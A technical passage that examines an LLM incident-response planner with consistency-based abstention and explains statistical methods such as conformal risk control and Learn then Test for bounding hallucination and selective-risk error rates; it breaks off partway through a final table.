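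Feedback also takes time. In a ransomware attack, a delay of a few minutes can let the malware encrypt more systems or spread to other machines. A higher threshold therefore has a drawback even when the digital twin already exists.

### The experiment

Hammar and colleagues tested the system on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. The attacks included ransomware, denial of service, SQL injection and multi-stage break-ins. The researchers ran every test five times with different random seeds. The datasets had no response plans, so they wrote reference plans by hand from the recorded timelines and methods of the attacks.

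Their system used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of incident response. They compared it with three much larger general models: the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. All three date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models, so the results do not show whether the system would beat a current model.

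The system needed an average of 12.02 actions to recover from an incident, 26% fewer than the 16.21 needed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three general models. The researchers' reported reduction of up to 30% fits the comparison with o3, which averaged 17.28 actions in their earlier experiment.

Without abstention, the hallucination rate rose from 0.02 to 0.06. If these are rates per action and the errors are independent, abstention lowers the chance that a 12-action plan contains at least one hallucination from about 52% to about 22%, so roughly one plan in five would still include a useless or harmful action.

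The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, presumably per incident, and 1.13 of these requests were unnecessary. About half of the abstentions seem to have held back an action that was already good enough. The system also abstained surprisingly rarely, considering how close the forecasts have to be. A likely reason is that the prompt lists the six recovery goals in their ideal order. If all three candidates address the same goal, the model will often forecast the same number of remaining actions for each, whether or not the actions would work on this network.

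### Did the other models get the same help?

When the system abstained, it received a written explanation of why its preferred action was effective or ineffective. Hammar and colleagues describe no such feedback for the three general models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 16.21 is also identical to its average in the earlier experiment, which used the same datasets without feedback, so the researchers probably reused the earlier results.

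The comparison is therefore between a small model with feedback and large models without it. Hammar and colleagues also do not specify who or what wrote the explanations that served as feedback in the experiment. If the explanations drew on the reference plans, the system received hints from the plans that the researchers used to grade it. A fairer test would give each general model the same number of evaluations and let it revise its plan.

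The main measure also excludes requests for feedback, because it counts only the actions in the final plan. If each request counted as one action, the average of 2.24 requests would raise the system's average to 14.26. That would still be better than 16.21, but the lead would shrink from 4.2 actions to about 2.

The averages may not be plain counts of actions either, because the earlier experiment counted an action with superfluous steps as two. If the researchers reused the old results for the general models, they had to keep this rule for the comparison to be valid.

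The small model's training data also gave it an advantage. In the earlier paper, Hammar and colleagues ran attacks on a test network to produce 500 training examples, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 generate similar ones until they had 68,000. The attacks on the test network included SambaCry, Shellshock and a third known exploit, all of which also appear in one of the four evaluation datasets, CSLE-IDS-2024. Most of the earlier planner's lead came from this dataset, where it needed 12.41 actions, 4.3 fewer than the best general model. On another dataset it was 1.1 actions ahead, and on the remaining two the difference was less than 0.2. The newer system uses a model fine-tuned in the same way, so part of its lead may also come from being tested on attacks that were in its training data.

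Fine-tuning also taught the model how to write its answers. Before the training, it already scored 0.93 out of 1 for choosing the right type of action, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. But only 16% of its actions matched the correct action in a held-out set. After the training, the F1 score was 0.97 and the match rate was 89%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly helped the model follow the style of the training examples more closely. If the reference plans for the 25 incidents have a similar style, a general model could lose points for good actions written in a different style.

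The experiments also involved no security operators working on a live incident. In Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations*, Hammar advised operators to check the earlier planner's suggestions against the available evidence. He expected it to help less with highly novel attacks, perhaps only in the early stages. Datasets of well-known exploits cannot represent such attacks.

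### Where the improvement comes from

In an ablation study, Hammar and colleagues removed parts of the new system in turn to find out which ones matter. Each removal made the results worse. Removing both the forecasts and the feedback raised the average recovery time from 12 to 21.

Results from the earlier planner suggest that the forecasts account for most of this difference. That planner had no feedback, and removing its forecasts raised the recovery time from 13.46 to 20.87 actions. Fine-tuning mattered even more, since the time rose to 25.68 without it. The newer system, which added abstention and feedback, took only 1.44 fewer actions to recover than the earlier planner. This comparison is rough because the earlier planner also looked up information about current threats online, and removing that step added 1.2 actions to its recovery time.

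A related system, which has no consistency threshold, supports this reading. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) also tests a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets. The system predicts which security alerts should follow an action, compares them with the alerts that arrive, and has GPT-5.2 revise its theory of the attack if the two differ too much. Recovery was up to 23% faster than with the general models. Fine-tuning and planning contributed most, while learning from the new alerts helped only a little. Gao and colleagues suspect that their test plans, typically five actions long, were too short for this learning to make much difference.

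The effect of abstention is harder to isolate because the system receives feedback only when it abstains, and removing one removes the other. The fall in the hallucination rate from 0.06 to 0.02 therefore reflects both withholding doubtful actions and telling the model what was right or wrong with them. A system that abstained and passed the case to an operator would need a separate test.

Forecasting also takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues needed an average of 20 minutes on one graphics processor to produce a plan with five actions, using three candidates and three simulations for each. Hammar and colleagues found that planning time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, but stays almost constant if several processors share the work.

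### A bound on learning from feedback

A threshold cannot make the candidates agree, so if the forecasts always differ, the system will keep abstaining. Hammar and colleagues therefore also analyze how quickly the model should learn from feedback.

They treat each step of the recovery as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among machines whose average payouts are unknown, and wants to lose as little as possible while finding out which one is best. Here the machines are the possible actions, and the payout is the time that an action saves. Regret is the total amount lost compared with choosing the best action in every round. After K rounds of feedback, the bound on the expected regret is

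regret ≤ C × √(|A| × K × ln K)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. The bound grows more slowly than K, so the average regret per round approaches zero. With C = 1 and ten possible actions, the values Hammar and colleagues use for their own plot, the bound is 12.9 after 8 rounds and 24.5 after 20. This is 1.6 and 1.2 actions per round.

The bound comes from known results about Thompson sampling, a strategy that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves a bound with essentially the same growth. Such results need a limit on the size or variability of the payouts, which Hammar and colleagues do not state. Without such a limit, no single constant can work, because measuring time in minutes instead of hours would multiply the regret by 60 and leave the right-hand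 side of the bound unchanged.

The guarantee is also weak when there are few rounds. For payouts between 0 and 1, *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) limits regret to 14 times the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the number of options. Regret in that setting can never exceed one per round, so with ten options the limit is uninformative until round 1,960. A security system has time for only a few rounds, and it chooses among far more than ten actions, written in free text.

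The first of the bound's two assumptions is that the model learns like an ideal Bayesian statistician. Under this assumption, if the evidence gives isolating the server a 60% chance of being the best action, the model must propose it 60% of the time. In general, this can hold at only one temperature, because changing the temperature changes how often the model proposes each action without adding any evidence.

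Hammar and colleagues cite *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) among the works that interpret in-context learning as approximately Bayesian, but that paper provides evidence against this assumption. Falck and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions stay the same on average when it fills in missing data itself. They should, because the model has learned nothing new. In experiments on simple artificial data, models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 violated this requirement, especially over longer sequences. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

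Language models also tend to explore too little. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), they often settle on an option that has worked before, whereas Thompson sampling keeps trying any option that could still be the best. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adds that exploration guided by language can become unstable when feedback is noisy or there are many options, and incident response can easily involve both.

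The second assumption is that the feedback is a number that, on average, equals the time the action actually saves. The experiment used written explanations instead. A digital twin could supply numbers, but they would be biased wherever the twin differs from the real network.

The measured results are more encouraging than the theory. The system's regret stopped growing after about eight of the 20 rounds of feedback, which suggests it had found an action close to the best one. This is evidence that feedback helped on these incidents, but it doesn't confirm either assumption.

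### Do the candidates end up agreeing?

As a corollary of the bound, Hammar and colleagues conclude that the candidates will eventually pass the threshold if the two assumptions hold and each step has a single best action. They argue that the set of candidates will at some point contain the best action, that it will then contain only that action, and that such a set is consistent.

The regret bound does not support this conclusion. It limits the total loss, so mistakes can continue forever as long as they become rarer. For example, a system that loses one action in each of rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making mistakes, but it makes only 100 in 10,000 rounds and stays within the bound for a suitable C.

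A bigger gap is that regret depends only on the selected action, while the score depends on all the candidates. Suppose every round produces the best action and two poor ones, with forecasts of 5, 11 and 11. The system selects the best action each time, so its regret is zero, but the score is 0.0007 and the system abstains in every round.

A stronger assumption would close most of this gap. Suppose each candidate were drawn independently from the ideal Bayesian probabilities, and the feedback gradually identified the best action. The chance that all three candidates are that action would then approach 100%. The forecasts would still have to be stable enough to give three identical actions nearly the same value.

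Even then, the process could stop too early, because it ends with the first set of candidates that passes, and three useless actions with equal forecasts pass just as easily as three copies of the best one. Misleading feedback could make this more likely by steering all the candidates towards the same mistake.

Hammar and colleagues suggest interrupting the process by hand if it does not settle within about 2 to 10 rounds. The operator then has to choose the next action without a recommendation, but has the test results for the actions the system tried.

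## Which error rate the threshold bounds

Hammar and colleagues set their threshold to keep a "hallucination probability" below 5%, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set theirs to limit a "hallucination risk". Despite their similar names, these are different error rates, and neither is the share of recommendations that are wrong. A system can meet Hammar and colleagues' 5% limit even when one in five of its recommendations is wrong.

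### Three error rates

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and would act wrongly in 200 of them if it never abstained, so the base error rate is 20%. With a threshold, it acts in 10 of those 200 cases and in 600 of the 800 cases where its action would be correct.

The pass rate of wrong actions is 10 out of 200, or 5%. The overall error rate is 10 out of all 1,000 cases, or 1%. The selective risk is 10 out of the 610 cases in which the system acts, or 1.6%.

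Now suppose that the score is much worse at recognizing correct actions, and only 40 of the 800 pass.

| | 600 correct actions pass | 40 correct actions pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cases acted on | 610 | 50 |
| Pass rate of wrong actions | 5% | 5% |
| Overall error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Selective risk | 1.6% | 20% |

With 40 correct actions, the selective risk equals the base error rate, so the threshold has not made the recommendations more reliable. The system passes 5% of the wrong actions and 5% of the correct ones. It would do equally well by abstaining at random 95% of the time.

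Two formulas connect the rates:

overall error rate = base error rate × pass rate of wrong actions

selective risk = overall error rate / coverage

The overall error rate cannot exceed the pass rate. The selective risk is at least as high as the overall error rate, and it can be much higher if the system rarely acts.

An operator deciding whether to trust a displayed recommendation needs the selective risk. A manager estimating how many wrong actions to expect per 1,000 incidents needs the overall error rate. The pass rate is mainly useful to the engineers who build the filter, because it measures how well the filter stops errors regardless of how many the model makes.

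### A bound on the pass rate

Hammar and colleagues calibrate their threshold only on hallucinated actions. They sort the consistency scores of these n cases from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

k = (n + 1) × (1 − κ), rounded up

where κ is the error limit. With n = 100 and κ = 0.05, the product is 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score. If all the scores differ, four of the 100 hallucinations lie above it.

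Suppose the chosen action in a new case is also a hallucination. If the case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 101 scores. The system acts only if the new score exceeds the 96th smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the top five places. The probability of this is 5/101, or 4.95%. For any n and κ, the probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most κ because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − κ).

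The "+ 1" accounts for the new case. Without it, the threshold would be the 95th smallest score, and a new hallucination would pass with probability 6/101, which is above 5%.

The proof uses only the ranking of the scores, not what they measure, so the bound holds for any consistency score and would hold even if the scores were random numbers.

The size of the calibration set determines how low κ can be. The strictest finite threshold is the highest calibration score, and a new hallucination has a 1/101 chance of scoring above all 100 calibration scores. For any smaller κ, the formula calls for the 101st smallest score, which doesn't exist. Hammar and colleagues then set the threshold to infinity, so the system always abstains. In general, a finite threshold requires κ to be at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of hallucinated cases in the calibration set. A limit of 1% therefore requires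 99 such cases, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999. If the model hallucinates in 6% of cases, as theirs did without abstention, finding 999 hallucinations means checking almost 17,000 actions by hand.

Tied scores can cause the same problem. If the forecasts were identical in five or more of the 100 cases, those cases would score 1, the maximum. The 96th smallest score would then also be 1, and no new case could exceed it. Hammar and colleagues got a threshold of 0.9, so at most four of their 100 hallucinations can have scored above that, and sets of useless actions with nearly identical forecasts were evidently uncommon in their calibration data. A system that counts votes would have the same problem if the model gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples on 5% or more of the questions it gets wrong.

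Because every calibration case is a hallucination, the 5% limit applies to the pass rate of wrong actions. It also limits the overall error rate, to at most 1% when the base error rate is 20%. It does not limit the selective risk, which also depends on how many correct actions pass, and the calibration set contains no correct actions. In the example with 200 wrong cases, at least 24% of the correct actions would have to pass for the selective risk to fall to 5%. A team could check this with a second set of cases in which the chosen action was correct.

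The bound covers only a single attempt, so the measured hallucination rate of 0.02, which includes retries after abstentions, does not test it.

### A bound on the overall error rate

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues define hallucination risk as the overall error rate. Their formula assigns each question a loss of 1 if the system answers it wrongly and 0 if the system answers correctly or abstains, then averages the losses over all questions, including the ones the system declines to answer. Their description of this risk as the expected proportion of unfiltered hallucinations "in the responses" sounds like selective risk.

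To limit it, they use a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The calibration set is an ordinary mix of questions that the model gets right and wrong. The system uses the lowest threshold at which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where the accepted errors are the calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly, and α is the error limit. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, the accepted errors plus one can be at most 5.05, so the rule allows four errors.

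The proof compares this threshold with an ideal one. Suppose we knew the answer to the new question and could calibrate on all 101 questions. The ideal threshold is the lowest one at which at most 5% of them, meaning at most five questions, are accepted errors. If the questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 101, so the chance that it is an accepted error is at most 5/101.

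The real threshold is never lower than the ideal one, because adding 1 counts the new question as an error. Raising a threshold can turn an accepted error into an abstention but never the reverse. The chance of a wrong answer to the new question is therefore at most 5/101 at the real threshold too.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the quantile rule of ordinary conformal prediction is a special case of their method, and Hammar and colleagues' rule has the same form. If every calibration case is wrong, each case that passes is an accepted error, and at a 5% limit both rules let four of 100 pass. Only the calibration sets differ, but that greatly changes what "5%" means. If about 20 of 100 ordinary questions are answered wrongly, letting four of those errors pass means accepting about 20% of wrong answers. Accepting only 5% of wrong answers would keep accepted errors to 1% of all questions,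 so that limit is about five times as strict.

Conformal risk control also keeps the average error rate from falling far below the limit when the scores are continuous and the base error rate is well above the limit. The gap is at most 2/(n + 1), so the average error rate here is between about 3% and 5%. The gap can be larger when scores take only a few values, because moving the threshold by one vote changes the decision on many questions at once. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues saw this on a dataset of questions about daily schedules. With 3,200 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the whole-number match count gave an average error rate of 6.5%, while the expected match count, which can be a fraction, gave 8.2%.

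### Why selective risk is harder to bound

A higher threshold never increases the overall error rate, but it can increase the selective risk. Suppose a system with a threshold of eight votes accepts answers to 50 calibration cases, and two are wrong. At nine votes it accepts 20, and the same two are wrong. The selective risk on the calibration cases rises from 4% to 10%. This can happen when a model repeats a few of its mistakes in every sample but varies more on questions it gets right.

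The proof of conformal risk control therefore fails for selective risk. To see exactly where, one can rewrite a limit on selective risk as a condition on an average. The selective risk is at most α if

(share of cases accepted and wrong) − α × (share of cases accepted) ≤ 0

With α = 0.05, each accepted error adds 0.95 to the total and each accepted correct answer subtracts 0.05, so 19 correct answers offset one error. Raising the threshold may remove those 19 correct answers and leave the error.

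Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail by an arbitrary amount when the loss sometimes rises with the threshold. Their repair replaces each case's loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) discusses this repair and a variant. The repair restores the guarantee, but it is useless for selective risk. An accepted correct answer contributes −0.05, but at a stricter threshold the system abstains on it and it contributes 0, so the repair counts it as 0. Correct answers then can't offset an error, so the rule always abstains.

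Selective risk is also harder to measure, because only accepted cases count. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows that, for a fixed threshold, the probability that the measured selective risk is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2mε²), where m is the number of accepted cases. With 200 accepted cases, the probability of an error of more than 10 percentage points is below 4%. With 25 accepted cases, the formula gives more than 100% for the same margin, so it is uninformative even if the calibration set contained thousands of cases.

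### Testing each threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem by testing thresholds one by one, which works whether or not the error rate falls as the threshold rises. For selective risk, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the thresholds to consider before looking at which calibration answers are correct.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted calibration cases, m, and the errors among them, e.
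3. Calculate the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in m cases if the true selective risk were exactly α. This is the p-value.
4. Certify the threshold if the p-value is small enough.

The p-value comes from the binomial distribution:

p = Σ C(m, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to e

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. With no errors, it is simply (1 − α)ᵐ. To certify a selective risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, 0.95ᵐ has to be 0.05 or less. This takes 59 accepted cases without an error, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485 and 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.0510. With one error it takes 93 cases, and with two it takes 124.

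These numbers are for a single threshold. If the designers test ten thresholds at the 5% level, the chance of certifying at least one bad threshold could be as high as 50%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. Each p-value must then be 0.005 or less, which takes 104 accepted cases without an error. With 95% confidence, every certified threshold meets the limit, so the designers can choose the lowest one without new data.

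The Bonferroni correction becomes stricter as the number of thresholds grows. In an image classification experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues considered 1,001 thresholds and allowed a 10% chance of failure, so Bonferroni would have required p-values of about 0.0001 or less.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The designers order the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient. They then test each one at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. They can certify a bad threshold only if they certify the first bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

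For example, suppose a team wants a selective risk of at most 5% and calibrates a system that takes ten samples per case.

| Votes required | Cases accepted | Errors | Measured selective risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.024 |
| 9 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.018 |
| 8 | 190 | 5 | 2.6% | 0.083 |

The team certifies a threshold of ten votes, then nine, but not eight, so the system will act on nine or more. At eight votes, the measured risk is 2.6% (five errors in 190 cases), but this is not enough evidence that the true risk is below 5%. If the team instead used a Bonferroni correction for three thresholds, each p-value would have to be below 0.017, and the team could not certify any of the thresholds.

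Fixed-sequence testing can fail when the strictest threshold accepts too few cases. If the first threshold accepts only 20 cases, its p-value is 0.36 even when none of them is an error, so the procedure stops before certifying any threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. Designers can choose the starting point this way because the number of accepted cases does not depend on which answers are correct.

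### Average and high-probability guarantees

Learn then Test also gives a different kind of guarantee from conformal risk control. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that conformal risk control guarantees an error rate averaged over both the calibration data and the new case. In practice, a team calibrates once and keeps the threshold, but the 5% limit applies to the average error rate over many repetitions of the whole process, each with a new calibration set.

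The error rate at this one threshold can be well above the average. With 100 calibration cases, a 5% limit, continuous scores and a high enough base error rate, the true overall error rate will be above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 8.9% for one set in 20. The same figures apply to the pass rate that Hammar and colleagues limit, because their rule also leaves four of 100 calibration cases above the threshold and their guarantee is also an average.

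Larger calibration sets reduce the spread but do not remove it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on images of polyps in the gut, where the error was the share of the polyp that the system missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average error over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the limit, but a large share of the splits must have exceeded it. Part of this spread came from the limited number of test images.

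A high-probability guarantee instead limits the chance of drawing a misleading calibration set. With 95% confidence, the error rate at the chosen threshold is at most 5%, averaged only over new cases. This guarantee requires more evidence, so for the overall error rate with 100 calibration cases, the exact binomial test allows one accepted error, while conformal risk control allows four.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues write that reliable decisions typically call for a high-probability guarantee, and they consider several ways to get one. An average guarantee already implies a weak version, because if the error rate averages at most 5%, the chance that it is 50% or more is at most 10%. Another method is to split the calibration data into parts, calibrate a threshold on each, and use the highest. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence this way takes three parts, each calibrated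 to a limit of about 1.8%. They left this method out of their experiments because it would have caused too many abstentions.

The bound also depends on the statistical formula. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive a 95% guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average. For the rule that allows four errors in 100 cases, this guarantee limits the overall error rate to 16.3%, whereas the exact binomial calculation gives a limit of 8.9% for the same data.

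An operator should generally ask for a high-probability guarantee on selective risk, such as "with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the recommendations this system shows are wrong". This is because the operator uses one threshold from one calibration set and sees only the cases in which the system acts. An average guarantee makes more sense for a vendor that calibrates the system separately for hundreds of customers. The vendor's average error rate would probably be close to or below the limit, but many customers could have error rates above it.

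### Recent methods for selective risk

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tried to limit selective risk with less calibration data or under weaker conditions. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, proposed a rule that looks much like conformal risk control. The rule sums (error − α) over the accepted calibration cases, where error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and α is the error limit. It then picks the most lenient threshold at which the sum is −1 or less. For a limit of 5%, this takes 20 accepted cases with no errors, 40 with one error and 60 with two. Learn then Test needs 59, 93 and 124 for the same error counts, when testing a single threshold at 95% confidence. LEC should need somewhat fewer cases because it aims only for an average guarantee.

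However, the guarantee does not hold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the LEC paper, gives an exact counterexample. A simple case also shows the problem. Suppose a model is wrong 6% of the time and the score carries no information. Every threshold then has a selective risk of 6%, so the only way to meet a 5% limit is to always abstain. But there is about a 29% chance that the 20 calibration cases with the best scores are all correct, in which case LEC chooses a threshold and the answers it allows are wrong 6% of the time. The same argument works for a model that is wrong half the time, although such a model would rarely get through calibration.

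The 2026 paper repairs the rule by starting from an anchor, a strict threshold whose selective risk is already below the limit. The anchor's margin is its coverage multiplied by the difference between the limit and its selective risk. An anchor that accepts half of all cases with a selective risk of 1% has a margin of 0.5 × (5% − 1%), or 0.02. The repaired rule can then use the calibration data to loosen the threshold, but only by a limited number of cases. With this margin and 1,000 calibration cases, the less restrictive of the paper's two conditions allows at most 21 cases beyond the roughly 500 that the anchor accepts.

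If the margin is known, the repaired rule has a valid average guarantee. Designers usually have to establish the margin on separate data, and the guarantee then holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. On three question-answering datasets, the method accepted more answers than the anchor alone but remained conservative when the margin was small. Much of the effort therefore goes into finding a safe anchor, which requires a high-probability test anyway.

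Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, takes another approach and adds a term for how unstable the threshold is. If removing one calibration case barely moves the threshold, the average error can exceed the limit only slightly. For selective risk, the extra term is

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one case is removed. With α = 0.05, 1,000 calibration cases and an average K of 5, β is just under one percentage point. Angelopoulos gives α + β as the limit on selective risk. But Wang, Ye and colleagues show that the underlying inequality yields only α + β/r, where r is the coverage. If the system acts on a quarter of cases, the excess is then almost four percentage points. Designers also have to estimate K from their data, and according to Wang, Ye and colleagues,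 the estimation method has no general guarantee for a limited sample.

High-probability methods are better justified. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) calculates an upper confidence limit on selective risk for each threshold in a fixed list and chooses the most lenient threshold whose limit is below α. With exact binomial limits, this is essentially Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction. The paper's theorem divides the permitted failure probability by the number of thresholds, but its printed algorithm omits this step and tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold. The algorithm as printed therefore lacks the theorem's guarantee. With just ten thresholds, the guaranteed confidence would fall from 95% to 50%.

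*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses fixed-sequence testing and compares three ways to calculate the evidence: Hoeffding's inequality, Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how much the errors vary, and a betting method. The betting method starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each accepted case that the error rate is below the limit. If the error rate were at or above the limit, the stake would have at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, so a tenfold gain certifies the threshold with 90% confidence.

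Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, the three methods certified 51, 72 and 80 thresholds at strict limits. These counts are low mainly because the models' base error rates were far above the limits, so any valid method must abstain often. Thresholds chosen without a statistical test missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

Some of the certification failures may also come from the formulas. To certify a 5% limit with 90% confidence when there are no errors, Kotte's Hoeffding formula requires 600 accepted cases and the Bernstein formula 141. The betting method needs at least 95, because Kotte caps the size of the bets. The exact binomial test needs only 45, but it works only if every output is either right or wrong, and some of Kotte's tasks give partial credit. The binomial test is the obvious choice for recommended actions that an expert labels as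 sound or hallucinated.

A single limit can also combine different kinds of mistake. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, separates wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to questions that have none, such as those that rest on a false premise. Wagner sets a limit for each kind and tests it with exact binomial bounds on separate data. The system uses two scores: the model's confidence in its answer, and an estimate of whether the question is answerable, taken from the model's internal activations. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this met both limits while keeping 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. But the limit for wrong answers was 50%, which is far too high for most decision support, and commercial services rarely give access to the internal activations that the second score requires.

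Wagner's results on questions with false premises show how a small sample can prevent certification. The largest model had 8 failures in 77 cases, a rate of about 10%, which was below the 15% limit. But the upper confidence bound was 18%, so the threshold failed the test. On held-out questions the rate was 6.6%.

All of these methods calibrate once and then keep the threshold fixed. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) adjusts the abstention rule after each round of feedback. According to the paper, no method can generally guarantee that selective risk stays below the limit at all times. The method aims to make the total excess over the limit grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the excess per round approaches zero. This gives an operator little protection in the first weeks of use, when the excess may still be large.

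A limit on selective risk also does not ensure that a system is useful, since the system could meet it by acting on one case in a hundred. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that the earlier methods it reviews maximize or report coverage but do not guarantee it together with selective risk. It therefore requires both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage, each at a stated confidence. The coverage requirement is easy to test with the same calibration data. If a system accepts 610 of 1,000 calibration cases, its designers can promise a minimum coverage of about 58% with 95% confidence.

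## How much abstention a lower error rate costs

A stricter threshold prevents some wrong recommendations but leaves operators more cases to handle on their own. The number of additional cases depends mostly on how well the consistency score separates right answers from wrong ones.

### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a system samples 20 answers to each of ten questions and uses the size of the largest group as the question's score. Its chosen answer is wrong on three questions, so the base error rate is 30%. The table lists the questions from the highest score to the lowest. Each row shows the coverage and selective risk if the system answers that question and all those above it.

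| Score | Chosen answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 19 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 18 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 17 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 15 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 14 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 12 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 11 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 7 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here the risk stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% at the first wrong answer, falls to 14% at 70% coverage, and reaches 30% at full coverage. Every score's curve ends at the base error rate because the system answers everything at full coverage.

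The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this area as the integral of selective risk over coverage from 0 to 1. With ten questions, it is roughly the average of the last column, which is 0.15.

A perfect score would rank the three wrong answers last. Selective risk would then stay at zero up to 70% coverage, and the area would be 0.06. With a score unrelated to correctness, selective risk would average 30% at every coverage level, and the area would average 0.30.

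A misleading score gives its highest values to wrong answers. Suppose all 20 samples agree on one wrong answer, while the other two wrong answers rank last. The curve now starts at 100%, falls to 12.5% at 80% coverage and rises to 30% at full coverage. No threshold brings the selective risk below 12.5%, and a strict threshold leaves a higher risk than a lenient one. The area is 0.32, slightly worse than for a useless score. Yet the right answer has the higher score in 14 of the 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A score can therefore rank answers better than chance overall and still put a wrong answer among the highest scores, which are the only ones that pass a strict threshold.

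The area also averages over levels of coverage that a system may never use. Designers who have already set an error limit should look at the highest coverage on the curve that stays within it. With a 5% limit on selective risk, a system using the score in the table can answer only three of the ten questions.

### The least abstention any method needs

Even a perfect score has to withhold some answers if the base error rate is above the limit. Let μ be the base error rate, α the limit and a the share of cases on which the system abstains. In the best case, the system would have been wrong in every case it withholds. A share of μ − a of all cases then remains wrong. For the overall error rate, this share must be at most α, so

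abstention rate ≥ μ − α

For selective risk, the remaining errors have to be at most a share α of the cases the system acts on. This means (μ − a)/(1 − a) ≤ α, which gives

abstention rate ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

With a base error rate of 30% and a limit of 5%, the system must abstain on at least 25% of cases if the limit applies to the overall error rate, and at least 26.3% if it applies to selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases acted on. In 1,000 cases with 300 errors, withholding 250 errors leaves 50, which is 5% of all cases but 6.7% of the 750 cases acted on. The system has to withhold 264 errors to bring the selective risk below 5%.

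Kotte proves a more general version for outputs that can be partly wrong. If each output can lose at most a share M of its credit, the minimum abstention rate for selective risk is (μ − α)/(M − α). With M = 0.5, the same base error rate and limit require at least 55.6% abstention, because withholding even the worst output removes only half an error.

These minimums depend only on the model's error rate and the limit, so a team can calculate them before it builds a threshold. In one of Kotte's tasks, extracting names from news text, a model with 3 billion parameters had an error rate of 42%, and one with 72 billion had 24%. At a 10% limit, the smaller model has to abstain on at least 35.6% of the texts and the larger one on at least 15.6%, however good the score is.

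### Why real scores need more

With a perfect score, the last few percentage points are cheap. Lowering the limit on selective risk from 5% to 1% raises the minimum abstention only from 26.3% to 29.3%. Real scores also withhold many right answers, and Kotte calls the extra abstention this causes the ordering gap. (For partly wrong outputs there is a second gap, because the system has to withhold outputs that still contain some correct material.)

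To see how large the ordering gap can be, suppose the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and 30% of answers are wrong before any abstention. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher.

| Ranking accuracy | Abstention for 5% overall error | Abstention for 5% selective risk |
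|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 26% |
| 95% | 31% | 37% |
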